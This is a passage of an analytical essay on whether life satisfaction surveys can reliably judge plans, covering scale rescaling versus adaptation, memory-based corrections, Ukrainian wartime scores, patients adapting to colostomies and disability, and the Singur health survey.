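The figure of 0.12 for faulty memory comes from an online survey. In January 2024, Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to place themselves on the ladder. Two weeks later, they asked the same people where they had stood two weeks before. The remembered scores were 0.12 lower on average than the original ones. People's standards can hardly have changed in that time, so the difference was probably an error of memory.

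Prati and Senik then use 0.12 for memories that go back five years. They assume that older memories are less reliable but not more biased, so the errors grow in both directions and the average error stays the same. As a test, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes from one and two years earlier, and the average error was about the same for both. This gives the assumption some support, but people can look up or work out a past income, so the test doesn't show whether they recall past feelings equally well.

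People may not recall their feelings at all. Easterlin explains the low remembered scores by saying that people think back to their old circumstances and judge them by their present standards. A man who now owns a house remembers his rented room and concludes that he must have been less satisfied there, although he was happy with it at the time. This matters little over two weeks, because few people's circumstances change that quickly, but it could matter a great deal over five years, and then 0.12 would be far too small.

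*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross that shows how this could happen. Students rated their study skills, took a course meant to improve them, and then recalled their first rating. The course had no effect on their skills, but students who gave themselves a 6 at the end remembered starting at 4. They believed that courses improve people, so they adjusted their memories to fit. Americans between 1959 and 2008 had much better reason to believe their lives were improving, and might have made the same adjustment.

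The result depends on the size of this error, because the method adds it up nine times. On Prati and Senik's figures, an error of about 0.74 points in each period would cancel the whole correction. They tried values up to 0.6 and still found that satisfaction rose, but in the shifting version the rise is less than two points instead of six. An error of 0.74 would be six times what they measured over two weeks. That is large but perhaps possible, since in another dataset they cite, South Africans asked about their lives two weeks before were already off by more than 0.4.

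Better survey data would not settle this. In the earlier example, the country's people answered 7 both before and after their circumstances and standards each rose by a point. If asked now to rate the past, they would report 6 whether they had rescaled or adapted. If they rescaled, they correctly remember a satisfaction of 7 but mark it one point more strictly. If they adapted, they judge their old circumstances by their new standards, which are one point higher. Asking people about the past only helps if we already know how they arrive at the answer.

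For example, Germans rated their lives 7.69 on average in 2020, slightly higher than in the two years before. In 2022, they rated 2020 from memory at 6.58, well below any of the years around it. Prati and Senik conclude that people lowered their standards during the pandemic lockdowns, which kept their answers up while their satisfaction fell. They draw the same conclusion about Ukrainians, who gave the same answers in wartime as before. But some Germans in 2022 may have remembered the lockdowns and inferred that they had been less satisfied, rather than remembering how satisfied they were.

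Prati and Senik report several checks that support their method. In a British panel of 990 people, life events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained about 3% of the yearly change in the raw answers, but 10 to 11% of the change in the corrected scores. The corrected scores also agreed more closely with what people said when asked directly whether they were more satisfied than a year ago. But we would expect both results even if people inferred their past satisfaction from their circumstances. Someone who has just paid off a debt would infer that life must have been worse with it, and this would raise the corrected score.

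In the German data, the death of a husband or wife lowered satisfaction by 0.60 points in the raw answers, but had almost no effect (−0.04 points) after the stretching correction. This odd result needs explaining, although it may be chance, since only 70 people in the sample lost a partner.

A more useful check is to compare the scores with later events, because people's later decisions do not depend on how they filled in a survey. Changes in the corrected scores predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than changes in the raw answers did, and predicted who would leave unemployment about as well. But circumstances also influence who marries, so even this check does not show that respondents remembered their feelings.

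A different objection is that each survey sampled different people. If everyone's life improves with age, but young people with low scores keep replacing old people who die with high scores, everyone could truthfully report progress while the average stayed the same. This can be only a small part of the explanation, because at 0.74 points every five years, a person would gain about eight points between the ages of 20 and 75, which is too much for a ten-step scale with an average of 6.6.

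### Other signs that the scale moves

Harrison looks for rescaling without relying on people's memories. If the satisfaction scale is stretching, each point covers a larger change in how people feel, so losing a job should take fewer points off their answers than it used to, even if it hurts just as much.

Harrison used about 650,000 answers from a German panel that interviewed the same people every year from 1991 to 2022. Of 13 candidate life events, five had data from the beginning and a clear effect on satisfaction throughout most of the period: losing a partner through death, becoming unemployed, separating, starting a relationship and moving in with a partner. For each event, Harrison estimated how much people's answers changed in the year it happened, allowing for their age and for how common the event was among people like them. The average effect, weighted by how precisely the data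 measured each one, was about 35% smaller in 2020 to 2022 than in the early 1990s.

If the events mattered as much as ever, each step on the scale must have grown by a factor of 1/0.65, or about 1.54. An average answer of 7.4 in recent years would then equal about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. The scale would have stretched by roughly 1.5% a year, compared with 2% in Prati and Senik's American figures. Two quite different methods give similar rates, which is encouraging, although the rates come from different countries and mostly different decades.

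The individual events fit the theory less well. If people had stretched their scale, the effect of every event should have shrunk by the same proportion. But the decline was clear only for unemployment, whose effect fell from about 0.6 points to 0.3, and for moving in with a partner. It was weak for new relationships. Separation and the death of a partner lowered people's answers about as much as before. Harrison thinks there were too few of these events to detect a decline, which is possible, as the estimates for both are imprecise.

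The two events with the clearest decline may really have come to matter less. Moving in together might have been a bigger step in 1991 than it is now, and losing a job is easier to bear if new ones are easy to find. Harrison tested one explanation of this kind, that richer people have savings to fall back on, and found that allowing for income did not remove the decline. This result also counts against the idea that rising incomes raised people's standards and so stretched the scale, because allowing for income should then have removed at least some of the decline. Harrison concedes that if rescaling is happening, it doesn't work the way economists usually suppose.

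The method cannot detect shifts either, just as sliding a ruler along a table does not change the length it measures. If Germans' idea of the worst possible life had become about four points worse since the 1990s, satisfaction would not have risen at all. When Prati and Senik asked Americans in 2024 about the previous five years, 32% said their idea of the worst possible life had got worse, 18% said it had got better, and about half said it had stayed the same. Asked about the best possible life, 42% now pictured a better one than before and 20% a worse one. People do seem to notice their standards changing, but the changes are less regular than a uniform stretch or shift.

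Fabian, who calls rescaling "scale norming", gives an example from New Zealand's visa lottery for people from Tonga. A few years after the lottery, researchers asked winners who had moved and applicants who had lost to place themselves on a ladder from the poorest to the rich. The winners had much higher incomes but put themselves no higher than the losers did. They also said that they stood 0.75 steps higher than they had in Tonga. Since their incomes really were higher, the winners must have changed what they meant by each step. Rescaling is harder to detect in reports of satisfaction, because we have no independent measure of satisfaction to check them against.

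Fabian also tried to deal with the problem of memory in a survey of 278 students and 1,050 other Australians. Respondents drew a line showing how their satisfaction had changed over the past ten years. They also gave a number for their satisfaction today and the number they would have given ten years earlier. A bad memory should distort the line and the numbers alike, so Fabian looked for people whose lines and numbers disagreed. One person drew a line that rose by nine points but gave the same number for both dates. By this test, 13.6% of respondents gave answers consistent with scale norming. For more than half of them, the line went one way and the numbers the other, and Fabian acknowledges that some of these people may have answered carelessly. The study suggests that scale norming exists, but not that it is common enough to double a nation's latent satisfaction.

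It may also be wrong to treat rescaling and adaptation as competing explanations. Fabian describes cases in which a change of scale itself changes how people feel. During a lockdown, someone might regularly compare their life with the lives of seriously ill people, and as a result rate their own life more generously and also feel better about it. The two formulas don't account for a change in how people rate their lives that then changes how satisfied they are.

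The most direct approach is to ask people what they were thinking when they chose their number. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) did this in long interviews for *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*. A later version, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, covers 100 people in the United Kingdom. The interviews broadly support the use of life satisfaction questions, but many people never use the top of the scale, and few describe its steps as evenly spaced. Major shocks also seem to change what the numbers mean to people. Together with the Tongan ladder, this makes some rescaling likely, though neither shows how much occurred in the United States.

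### A forecast of no change

Suppose a planner proposes a society without cancer or poverty, whose residents are forecast to score 7.1, the same as people today. If people adapt completely, the residents will be no more satisfied than we are, and evaluators who care only about satisfaction have no reason to choose the plan. But if people only rescale their answers, the residents may be far more satisfied than almost anyone alive now. The score could be 7.1 in either case, so a rule that requires plans to raise it could reject some of the best ones.

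People may also avoid reaching the top of the scale. Fabian suggests that someone who already answers 8 and expects life to keep improving will see that few higher numbers are left. They may keep answering 8 but use it to mean a better life than before. Cantril's wording could make this worse, because few people want to say that their life can't get any better. The forecast would then miss more of a plan's benefit the better the plan was.

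Rescaling can also hide a decline. If a plan gradually made life worse, residents might come to expect less and rate their lives more generously, so that the score held steady while their satisfaction fell. A rule of accepting any plan that keeps the score at its present level would then allow a bad plan.

If evaluators asked for a forecast corrected along the lines of Prati and Senik's, the corrected score would rise whenever people remembered the past as worse, even if the present were no better. A planner searching for high scores could fill the schools with grim accounts of life in the 2020s. Residents would then rate their old lives lower, and the corrected score would rise as if their lives had improved.

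## Ukraine, 2018 and 2023: the same score before and during a war

A rule that accepts anything that keeps the score at its present level would have allowed the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the Gallup World Poll, Ukrainians rated their lives at an average of 4.66 on the Cantril ladder in 2018 and 4.67 in the summer of 2023, about a year and a half into the full-scale war. Both figures come from Prati and Senik, who used 1,954 interviews from the two years. Averages from samples of this size can easily be off by 0.2 points, so the ratings may have fallen slightly, but not by much.

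Ukraine was already in conflict in 2018. *Internal Displacement and Subjective Well-Being* (Perelli-Harris, Zavisca and colleagues, 2023) reports that the conflict that began in 2014 had already displaced nearly 1.8 million people. The score may also have risen and fallen between the two surveys. Ukraine dropped from 105th place in the 2024 World Happiness Report to 111th in the 2025 edition (UNN, *Ukraine fell to 111th place in the happiness ranking*, 2025) and was 111th again in 2026 (UNN, *Ukraine again ranked 111th in the happiness index*). The ranking averages three years of surveys (Ukrainian News Agency, *Finland named the happiest country in the world for 8th time*, 2025), so the 2024 edition still included 2021, the last year before the full-scale invasion, and the 2025 edition replaced it with 2024. Higher answers in 2021 than in 2024 could explain the drop, although a country's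 rank also depends on how other countries do. If Ukrainians did give higher answers in 2021, evaluators who compared the wartime score with that year's would have seen a fall that the comparison with 2018 does not show.

### Remembering a better life

In 2023, Gallup also asked people where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. Ukrainians rated their lives in 2018 at 6.56, almost two steps above the 4.66 that Gallup had recorded at the time. It is unusual for people to rate the past above the present. In every American survey from 1959 to 2008, people on average rated the past lower.

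Prati and Senik attribute the gap to rescaling: people rated their lives more generously in 2023, so a life rated 4.66 in 2018 would have been rated over 6.5. If the whole scale shifted, it moved down by two steps, and latent satisfaction fell from 4.66 to 2.66. If the scale shrank towards a fixed bottom, latent satisfaction fell to 3.26. They describe this second fall as almost two steps, but the figures in their appendix give 1.4. Someone who answered 5 in 2023 would have answered 3 in 2018 if the scale shifted, and about 3.5 if it shrank.

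The shift is easier to believe, because the shrinking version assumes that the war didn't change Ukrainians' idea of the worst possible life. But if only that idea changed, and their idea of the best possible life did not, the same arithmetic gives a fall in satisfaction of more than three steps. The size of the fall is therefore quite uncertain even if rescaling explains the whole gap.

Prati and Senik add that Ukraine's economy grew by 5.3% in 2023, which they take as a sign that their correction picks up more than economic growth. But one year of growth is weak evidence about a change over five years. Other evidence suggests that many people had become poorer. The World Bank's *Listening to Citizens of Ukraine Survey* (2025) puts the poverty rate at 34% in 2023, and about 60% of its respondents that spring said their finances were worse than before the invasion.

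### The first year of the pandemic

Something similar happened in 2020, when more than half of the world's population lived under lockdown at some point. Prati and Senik cite figures showing that cases of anxiety and depression rose by about 25% worldwide. Yet in three quarters of the countries surveyed, people were on average at least as satisfied with their lives as in the three years before.

Germans, for example, reported slightly more satisfaction in 2020 than in 2019, but two years later they remembered 2020 as about 0.6 points worse. The French reported an average of 6.72 in 2020, their highest between 2016 and 2023, but a year later they remembered it as 5.96.

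The French figures are less convincing than they look. In 2020, people rated both the present and the previous year at 6.72, so they had not noticed any decline. Prati and Senik's corrected score falls by 0.11 points that year, but all of that fall comes from their 0.12-point allowance for faulty memory. However, in every other year, the French rated the present higher than the year before, and the pandemic seems to have interrupted this pattern. Only people's retrospective answers in 2021 suggest that 2020 was a really bad year.

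### Other explanations

An explanation of the Ukrainian figures has to account for both the unchanged score and the high remembered one. Most alternatives to rescaling explain only the unchanged score.

One of them is timing. Prati and Senik cite Easterlin and O'Connor, who explain the flat pandemic scores in Europe by the dates of the surveys. If interviewers call between two waves of infection, they miss the worst. In Ukraine, Gallup did all its 2023 interviews in eight days, which may have been better or worse than the rest of the year. But an unusually good week would not lead people to remember 2018 as far better than it had seemed at the time. In France, timing is a less likely explanation because the survey ran every quarter.

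Another possibility is that the war hurt some regions badly and others much less, as Coupe and Obrizan proposed in 2016 for the earlier fighting. About a third of Gallup's weighted sample lived in the east. If satisfaction there fell by two points, it would have had to rise by about one point everywhere else to keep the national average the same. A rise that large is hard to explain, though solidarity might have helped. Quartz (2023) reports that acts of kindness became much more common in Ukraine during 2022 and rarer in Russia. People who share a cause and help their neighbours may be more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, in which case the unchanged score would be partly right. Still, people who felt as satisfied as ever would have no obvious reason to rate their old lives two steps higher.

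Nostalgia could inflate these memories, since an ordinary year before the invasion may look wonderful to someone who spends nights in a shelter. To account for the whole gap, it would have to add 1.9 points to people's memories. The memory errors measured over two weeks are much smaller and in the opposite direction. Prati and Senik advise against using their American estimate of this error outside Western countries, but leaving it out only reduces the estimated shift in the scale from 2.0 steps to 1.9. The more serious problem is that we can't infer how people in a war remember life before it from a two-week test on Americans in peacetime.

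Ukrainians may also have adapted, and rated their old lives, with the family together and the power on, by the lower standards of 2023. If so, they could have been about as satisfied in 2023 as in 2018. As in the American case, we can't tell from memories whether people adapted or rescaled. If they did both, the true fall in satisfaction is between zero and Prati and Senik's estimate.

### Who answered the phone

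Gallup's *Ukraine 2023 Technical Document* (2023) reports that interviewers called randomly generated mobile numbers and spoke to 1,000 people aged 15 or over. They could not reach some occupied territories "with entrenched Russian control", where Ukrainian mobile operators have no coverage. These territories held about 10% of the population.

Gallup does not list the territories, but it had been unable to reach some of them for years. In Diplomatic Courier's *Ukraine speaks, Gallup listens to voices inside a war zone*, an interview about the 2022 survey, Gallup explains that it could still phone people in the areas Russia had seized that year, but not in places Russia had held since 2014, such as Crimea. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2024) puts the excluded share at about 12% in August 2024, and its *Ukraine 2024 Methodology* (2025) puts it at 10% for another survey that October.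 Gallup's *Ukraine 2025 Methodology* (2026) mentions no excluded territory, although that survey also relied on mobile phones.

Even where the phones worked, few people took part. Gallup's response rate in 2023 was 9%. PONARS Eurasia's *How reliable are polls in wartime Ukraine* reports that when a Kyiv polling institute phoned everyone it had interviewed in 2019 in October 2022, just under 20% answered its questions. That survey did not include Ukrainians who had gone abroad, and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, counted about six million of them in mid-2023.

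Gallup weights its answers so that the sample resembles the population. About 56% of respondents had finished higher education, compared with 15% of the population, so each person without a degree counted roughly seven times as much as a graduate. But for age, sex and region, Gallup used population estimates from 1 January 2022, before the full-scale invasion. If a woman from Kharkiv had fled to Poland, Gallup would have made up for her absence by giving more weight to people who were still in the east and willing to talk. This keeps the regions in proportion, but it assumes that those who left would have answered like those who stayed.

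The interview method may also have raised the score a little. In 2018, Gallup still interviewed people face to face in nearby Poland, Moldova and Romania. If it did the same in Ukraine, the later switch to phones would have raised the score, since people tend to report higher satisfaction over the phone.

These gaps could hide a good deal of misery, but they probably don't explain the remembered score. Suppose that a quarter of the people who lived in Ukraine before the invasion were out of reach in 2023, and that they would have answered 2 on average. Including them would lower the average from 4.67 to about 4.0. Now suppose that the people Gallup did reach really had been at 6.56 in 2018. The missing quarter would then have needed an average below zero to bring the whole country down to 4.66, which is impossible. (This assumes that non-response distorted the two surveys about equally, and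 with a response rate of 9% nobody can be sure of that.)

### People whom no survey asks

A soldier who died in 2022 may have answered 3 or 8 in 2018, but Gallup's 2023 average leaves him out, and better phone coverage could not have changed that. A plan can therefore do terrible harm without lowering its score, which is the third of the four failures.

If five people in a village rate their life satisfaction 8, 8, 8, 4 and 2, their average is 6. If the two least satisfied people die, flee or move into an institution where nobody interviews them, the average rises to 8, although nobody's life has improved. A planner could also reach 8 by helping those two people until they were as satisfied as their neighbours. Both plans would get the same score, so choosing plans by score would not favour the one that helps.

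Evaluators could guard against this by listing the villagers before the plan begins and accounting for all five afterwards. They could trace and interview those who moved away, but they would have to choose a score for those who died. If they scored each of the two dead people as 0, the average would be 24/5 = 4.8, and the plan would fail. However, a 0 on the ladder means the worst possible life, and a survey can't establish whether being dead is better, worse or equally bad.

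Even in peacetime, household surveys usually leave out people in prisons, care homes and barracks, and people with severe dementia may be unable to answer wherever they live. A model trained on such surveys to forecast satisfaction would learn to predict the answers of people who can be interviewed, and might miss harm to anyone else.

A forecast can cover some people who do not exist yet, such as the residents of a city planned for 2080. But if those residents live well by using up the city's groundwater, the forecast will miss the people who go thirsty in 2180 unless evaluators extend it that far. Animals can never answer a life satisfaction survey, so although cheaper meat might raise the residents' satisfaction slightly, the score would be the same whether the animals lived in fields or in cages.

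Evaluators who saw only Ukraine's scores of 4.66 and 4.67 would not have known about the deaths, the occupation or the millions of people who had fled. There is plenty of other evidence of the war, so we don't have to rely on anyone's memory to know what the scores missed. Memory matters for the further claim that the people who stayed and answered the phone had become much less satisfied. If they remembered 2018 well, the score was misleading even about them, but if they had adapted, it may have been roughly right about them while no longer including the people who suffered most.

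## Patients who report good lives after illness or injury

It is easier to study how people adapt to illness or injury than to war, because a war changes so much at once, while a person can lose the use of their legs or kidneys and life around them goes on much as before. The best-known evidence that people adapt to such losses, and to good fortune, is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 non-winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the non-winners at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking to a friend.

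The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, which is above the middle of the scale and higher than most people would guess. But it is also almost a point below the non-winners' rating, on a scale with only five steps. Later accounts tended to report the surprisingly high rating and leave out the gap. The study became the standard illustration of the hedonic treadmill, and some psychologists cited it as showing that paralysed people are hardly less happy than people who can walk. Journalists preferred the finding about lottery winners. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* uses it to conclude that a lottery can't buy happiness, though the study included only 22 winners. The study also interviewed each group only once, so it could not show anyone returning to an earlier level of happiness.

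Surveys that follow the same people for years find that adaptation to disability is usually partial. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated in 2008, from a British panel, that people regain about half of the initial fall in life satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Someone who dropped from 7 to 5 would settle at about 6 if the disability was moderate and 5.6 if it was severe. Replication Index's *Subjective Wellbeing* also concludes that early claims of almost complete adaptation rested on weak evidence, and that disability often lowers satisfaction permanently, especially when a person's health keeps getting worse. People born with a disability often report higher wellbeing than those who acquire one later, perhaps because they never had to give up goals they had formed before becoming disabled.

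Lottery winners do not fully adapt either. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

### Colostomies and the price of a cure

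Some patients do seem to recover almost completely. A colostomy is an operation that brings the end of the bowel out through an opening in the belly, so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, so researchers can study a rare group of people who have lived with a condition and now live without it.

In *Misremembering colostomies* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public. Mood hardly differed between the groups. In a lecture published as *QALYs VERSUS EXPERIENCE* (2008), Kahneman said he found this almost impossible to believe.

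The survey also asked about colostomies using a different method, the time trade-off. Patients imagined they had 10 years (120 months) left to live and said how many of those months they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowels. Someone who would give up 18 months values 102 healthy months as much as 120 with a colostomy, so life with a colostomy scores 102/120 = 0.85 on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

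Health economists use these values to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility* (Menzel, 2020) gives the example of people with paraplegia who would give up a tenth of their remaining lives to regain the use of their limbs. Life with paraplegia then has a value of 0.9. Keeping such a person alive for 10 years produces 9 QALYs, while curing their paraplegia for 10 years adds only 1.

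The results for colostomy appear in Jeong and Cairns (2016), *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*. The last column converts them into months out of 120.

| Who answered | Value of life with a colostomy | Months given up |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 19 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 43 |
| The public | 0.63 | 44 |

Current patients therefore felt about as good as everyone else, yet would have given up more than a year and a half out of ten to be rid of the colostomy. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, report a more extreme case. They used experience sampling for a week and found only small differences in mood between dialysis patients and healthy people. But in an older study, many dialysis patients were willing to give up over half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

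"No difference in mood" should probably read "little difference". Jeong and Cairns list two other comparisons, based on general health questionnaires, in which people with such an opening scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than those without. *Quality of Life and Functional Outcomes After Rectal Cancer Surgery* (2026) followed 38 patients with a colostomy and 61 without. Those with a colostomy were generally worse off after one month, but by six months the two groups no longer differed significantly in overall health. With so few patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

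The gap between current and former patients is odder, since both groups have lived with a colostomy. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients did not remember that time accurately and instead relied on a theory about how bad it must have been. This fits the figures fairly well, since former patients gave almost the same value as people who had never had a colostomy. Kahneman adds that current patients also misremember the past, recalling themselves as much happier before the operation than healthy people actually are.

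Another explanation doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Kahneman argues that people value changes from their current situation rather than the states themselves, and that this starting point makes a large difference. A current patient would see normal bowels as a gain, while a former patient would see a colostomy as a loss, and people generally mind losses more than they value gains of the same size. *It must be awful for them* likewise argues that patients and the public may disagree because they have different starting points, rather than because either side over- or undervalues the condition.

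### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes. In 2011, Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the syndrome. They invited 168 members, and 91 (54%) responded. Of the 65 who answered the questions about quality of life, 47 (72%) said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy.

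Those who did not answer may well have been worse off. If all of them were unhappy, the share of happy members would fall to 47 out of 168, or 28%. Even that would be more than many people expect. People who had lived with the syndrome longer tended to be happier. This could be because they adapted, or because the unhappiest died sooner or left the association.

The survey used an unusual scale, from −5 for the worst period of the respondent's life to +5 for the best period before the syndrome. The happy group's median answer was +3. Respondents had lived through both periods, so they could not raise their scores by imagining a more modest "best possible life". But the worst period may have been the weeks after the stroke or accident that paralysed them, which would raise their rating of almost any other period.

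Not everyone with a good score wanted their life prolonged by every possible means. Among all respondents, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia.

### Recovery, a looser scale or a lasting wish

A patient who rates their life satisfaction 7 both before a loss and a few years after it may really be as satisfied as before. Or the patient may be less satisfied but now give a higher rating to the same level of satisfaction, the rescaling that also complicates the American and Ukrainian figures. Or the patient may be content and still very much want the old life back.

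The main evidence that recovery is real comes from mood reports that dialysis patients gave during the day, which didn't require them to sum up their lives or remember anything. Loewenstein and Ubel also checked whether patients pretend to be happier than they are. They phoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their own clinic. They told the other half only that university researchers were asking local people about their satisfaction. Both groups reported equal satisfaction, although mentioning the clinic did make people think about their illness, since that group's answers about life and about health were more closely related.

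Rescaling does happen in some health surveys. Loewenstein and Ubel found that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than young people do, and so report less of a decline than they would on a fixed scale. To test whether rescaling explains patients' high ratings, they asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate life with 26 other problems, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If patients rated everything more generously, they would have given these problems higher ratings too, but they did not. Patients also ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the other problems than healthy people did, and a looser scale cannot change a ranking. The test is a good one, but patients might still use a different standard for their own lives than for a list of misfortunes.

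Health researchers more often use the "then-test", in which patients rate their past again from the present. As Prati and Senik point out, it works much like their own correction of the American scores, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a woman answers 7 before her colostomy, 7 while she has it and 7 after surgeons reverse it. While she has the colostomy, she remembers her old life as a 9. After the reversal, she remembers life with the colostomy as a 5. Her satisfaction may have fallen to 5 during the colostomy, when she also rated her life two points more generously. Or it may have stayed at 7 throughout, and she exaggerated the difference both times because she believed that a colostomy ruins people's lives. Both explanations fit all her answers. Real patients' memories follow this pattern, so researchers cannot tell from the then-test whether patients rated their lives more generously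 while ill or misremembered the past.

The time trade-off is the evidence for a lasting wish. Kahneman objects that healthy people's answers to such questions mostly reveal how much they fear the condition. His objection is a good reason to distrust the public's figure of 0.63, but it is much less convincing for people who live with a colostomy every day and would still give up 18 months of life to be without it.

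Current patients who would give up months of life for a cure may wrongly remember their old lives as much happier. If so, they may be hoping for an improvement in mood that a cure would not bring, since former patients were in no better mood than current ones. Loewenstein and Ubel think that patients want something else, such as being able to do more with their lives, which people value even if it doesn't change how they feel from day to day. In support, they describe an exercise in which people thought about how their reactions to past events had faded. Afterwards, people rated life with paraplegia or an amputation more highly. But when others did the exercise before answering questions about paraplegia, amputation, colostomy or chronic pain, they were willing to give up about as much life to avoid these conditions as people who had not done it. If their answers had depended on expecting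 to be miserable, the exercise should have reduced the amount of life they would give up. These people were imagining a disability rather than living with one, so the experiment does not show what current patients hope to gain from a cure.

Patients can truly recover their well-being and still have a lasting wish for their former health, and together these explain most of the findings. A satisfaction score reflects the recovery but can miss the wish entirely.

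### Whether to believe the cured

The philosopher Nir Eyal would trust former patients more than current ones. Menzel quotes the question of why, if dialysis is so good, people who no longer need it think it was so bad. Eyal's *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020) starts from the observation that patients' ratings often become more positive over several years, and proposes correcting for this by comparing the ratings of current and former patients. In the colostomy figures, the ratio of former patients' ratings to current patients' ratings is 0.64/0.84, or about 0.76. If patients with a similar condition rated it at 0.90, the corrected value would be 0.90 × 0.64/0.84, or about 0.69.

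Menzel doubts that former patients are the better judges. Their relief may make them forget how well they had coped, and they want the treatment they chose to have been worthwhile. Eyal would also apply the correction to incurable conditions, using the ratio from similar curable ones. Menzel replies that incurable conditions have no former patients, so the corrected value would describe the experience of people who do not exist.

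Menzel seems to have the stronger argument on colostomies, because former patients' answers closely resemble those of people who have never had one. Menzel's case would be weaker if former patients could name something specific they had stopped noticing, such as the trips they no longer took.

### What outsiders get wrong

Many disabled people would object to treating a high score as a puzzle to explain away, as we have so far in this discussion. The simplest explanation may be that outsiders know little about such lives, and on this view the survey results correct a prejudice.

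For some people, a colostomy is an improvement. New Mobility's *The Joy of Colostomy* quotes a man with quadriplegia who used to spend hours on bowel care, depended on an attendant and worried about accidents in public. With a colostomy, he could travel with friends for the first time in over nine years. *Colostomy and quality of life after spinal cord injury*, a systematic review, includes a study of 26 patients, 40% of whom had spent over an hour at a time on bowel care. After the operation none did, and 88% needed 15 minutes or less. A healthy person who imagines a colostomy compares it with normal bowels, which these patients did not have.

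How bad a condition is also depends on where a person lives. *Surviving rectal cancer at the cost of a colostomy*, a survey in ten countries, found that in every country except Egypt, over 80% of patients rated their satisfaction with life with a colostomy as good or acceptable. In Israel and Egypt, more than half felt restricted by it to some extent or a lot, and most felt embarrassed. Fewer patients in northern Europe felt restricted or embarrassed. Some of this difference may come from how people in different countries answer surveys, but a colostomy is also harder to live with when neighbours find the bag disgusting or there are no clean public toilets nearby.

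If officials use outsiders' ratings to decide whom to treat, and the public values life with some disability at 0.6, then saving a disabled person for ten years counts as 6 QALYs, compared with 10 for someone in full health. Disabled people themselves would usually give a higher rating, but Menzel argues that using their ratings also creates a problem. A woman who would give up one year in ten to walk again is not saying that her life is worth less to her than other people's lives are to them. But if she protects herself by rating it at 1.0, a cure appears to be worth nothing. No single number can express both of her reasonable beliefs, that her life is as valuable as anyone's and that a cure would be a great benefit.

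Outsiders can also be too optimistic. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* that people in pain rated pain as worse than the public did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign. So the disability-rights reply gives us a reason to listen to the people concerned, whether their answers are better or worse than we expected.

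### A plan that takes something away

Suppose a planner proposes a city whose residents are never allowed to move away. The forecast shows average satisfaction dropping from 7 to 5.5 in the first year and returning to 7 by the fifth. Evaluators who look only at year five would approve the plan.

The high life satisfaction that disabled people report does not support that decision. It shows that people can live well after a loss, which is a reason to respect those lives and pay for support that makes them easier. Hardly anyone concludes from it that governments should stop trying to prevent spinal injuries. Yet Loewenstein and Ubel warn that a government guided only by people's feelings could treat an increase in paraplegia as neither good nor bad. Evaluators guided only by the satisfaction score in year five would make the same mistake about losing the freedom to leave.

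Evaluators could do better by also asking for a forecast of how many of their ten remaining years residents would give up to be allowed to leave. If the answer is two, the plan has taken something important from them that the satisfaction score does not show. If the answer is none, residents may not miss the freedom, although some people refuse to trade away any length of life, and others may have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Evaluators could also ask people who had left the city, but there are none if leaving is impossible, just as there are no former patients of an incurable disease.

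Making a loss permanent might even raise reported life satisfaction. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed patients for six months after a colostomy or a similar operation. At the start, 41 said their operation was reversible and 30 said it was permanent. Which kind a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy. On the Cantril ladder, patients with a permanent operation rose from 5.57 one week after leaving hospital to 6.89 at six months, while those with a reversible one fell from 5.80 to 5.29. Life satisfaction followed the same pattern, although both groups had similar trouble with their symptoms. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who expect their old life back don't make the effort to get used to the new one, or that they keep comparing the two.

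The study is small, and only 33 patients gave usable answers both at the start and at six months. The hopeful group's decline may also reflect which patients remained in the analysis. By six months, 13 patients had reported that surgeons had reversed their operations, and the researchers left out their later scores. The remaining patients were still waiting, and some may have been disappointed by the delay.

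If the effect is real, it is a problem for testing plans in small, reversible steps, as Drexler recommends. Residents of a trial city who knew they could soon leave might report lower satisfaction than residents of a city they could not leave. A planner that learned this from past surveys and searched for the highest score would have a reason to propose permanently preventing residents from leaving.

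## Deprived people who report being content

Most patients who adapt to an illness can remember being healthy, but people who have been poor or mistreated all their lives have no better life to remember, and they may be content because they never learned to expect more. The economist Amartya Sen has raised this objection to judging lives by how satisfied people are with them. His best-known example is a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine.

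### The widows of Singur

*General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reports what villagers told the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health about their health. Sen used the results in his 1984 essay "Rights and Capabilities". According to course notes from Pomona College, which quote the figures via the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, and no widow chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tended to be worse fed and in worse health than most people.

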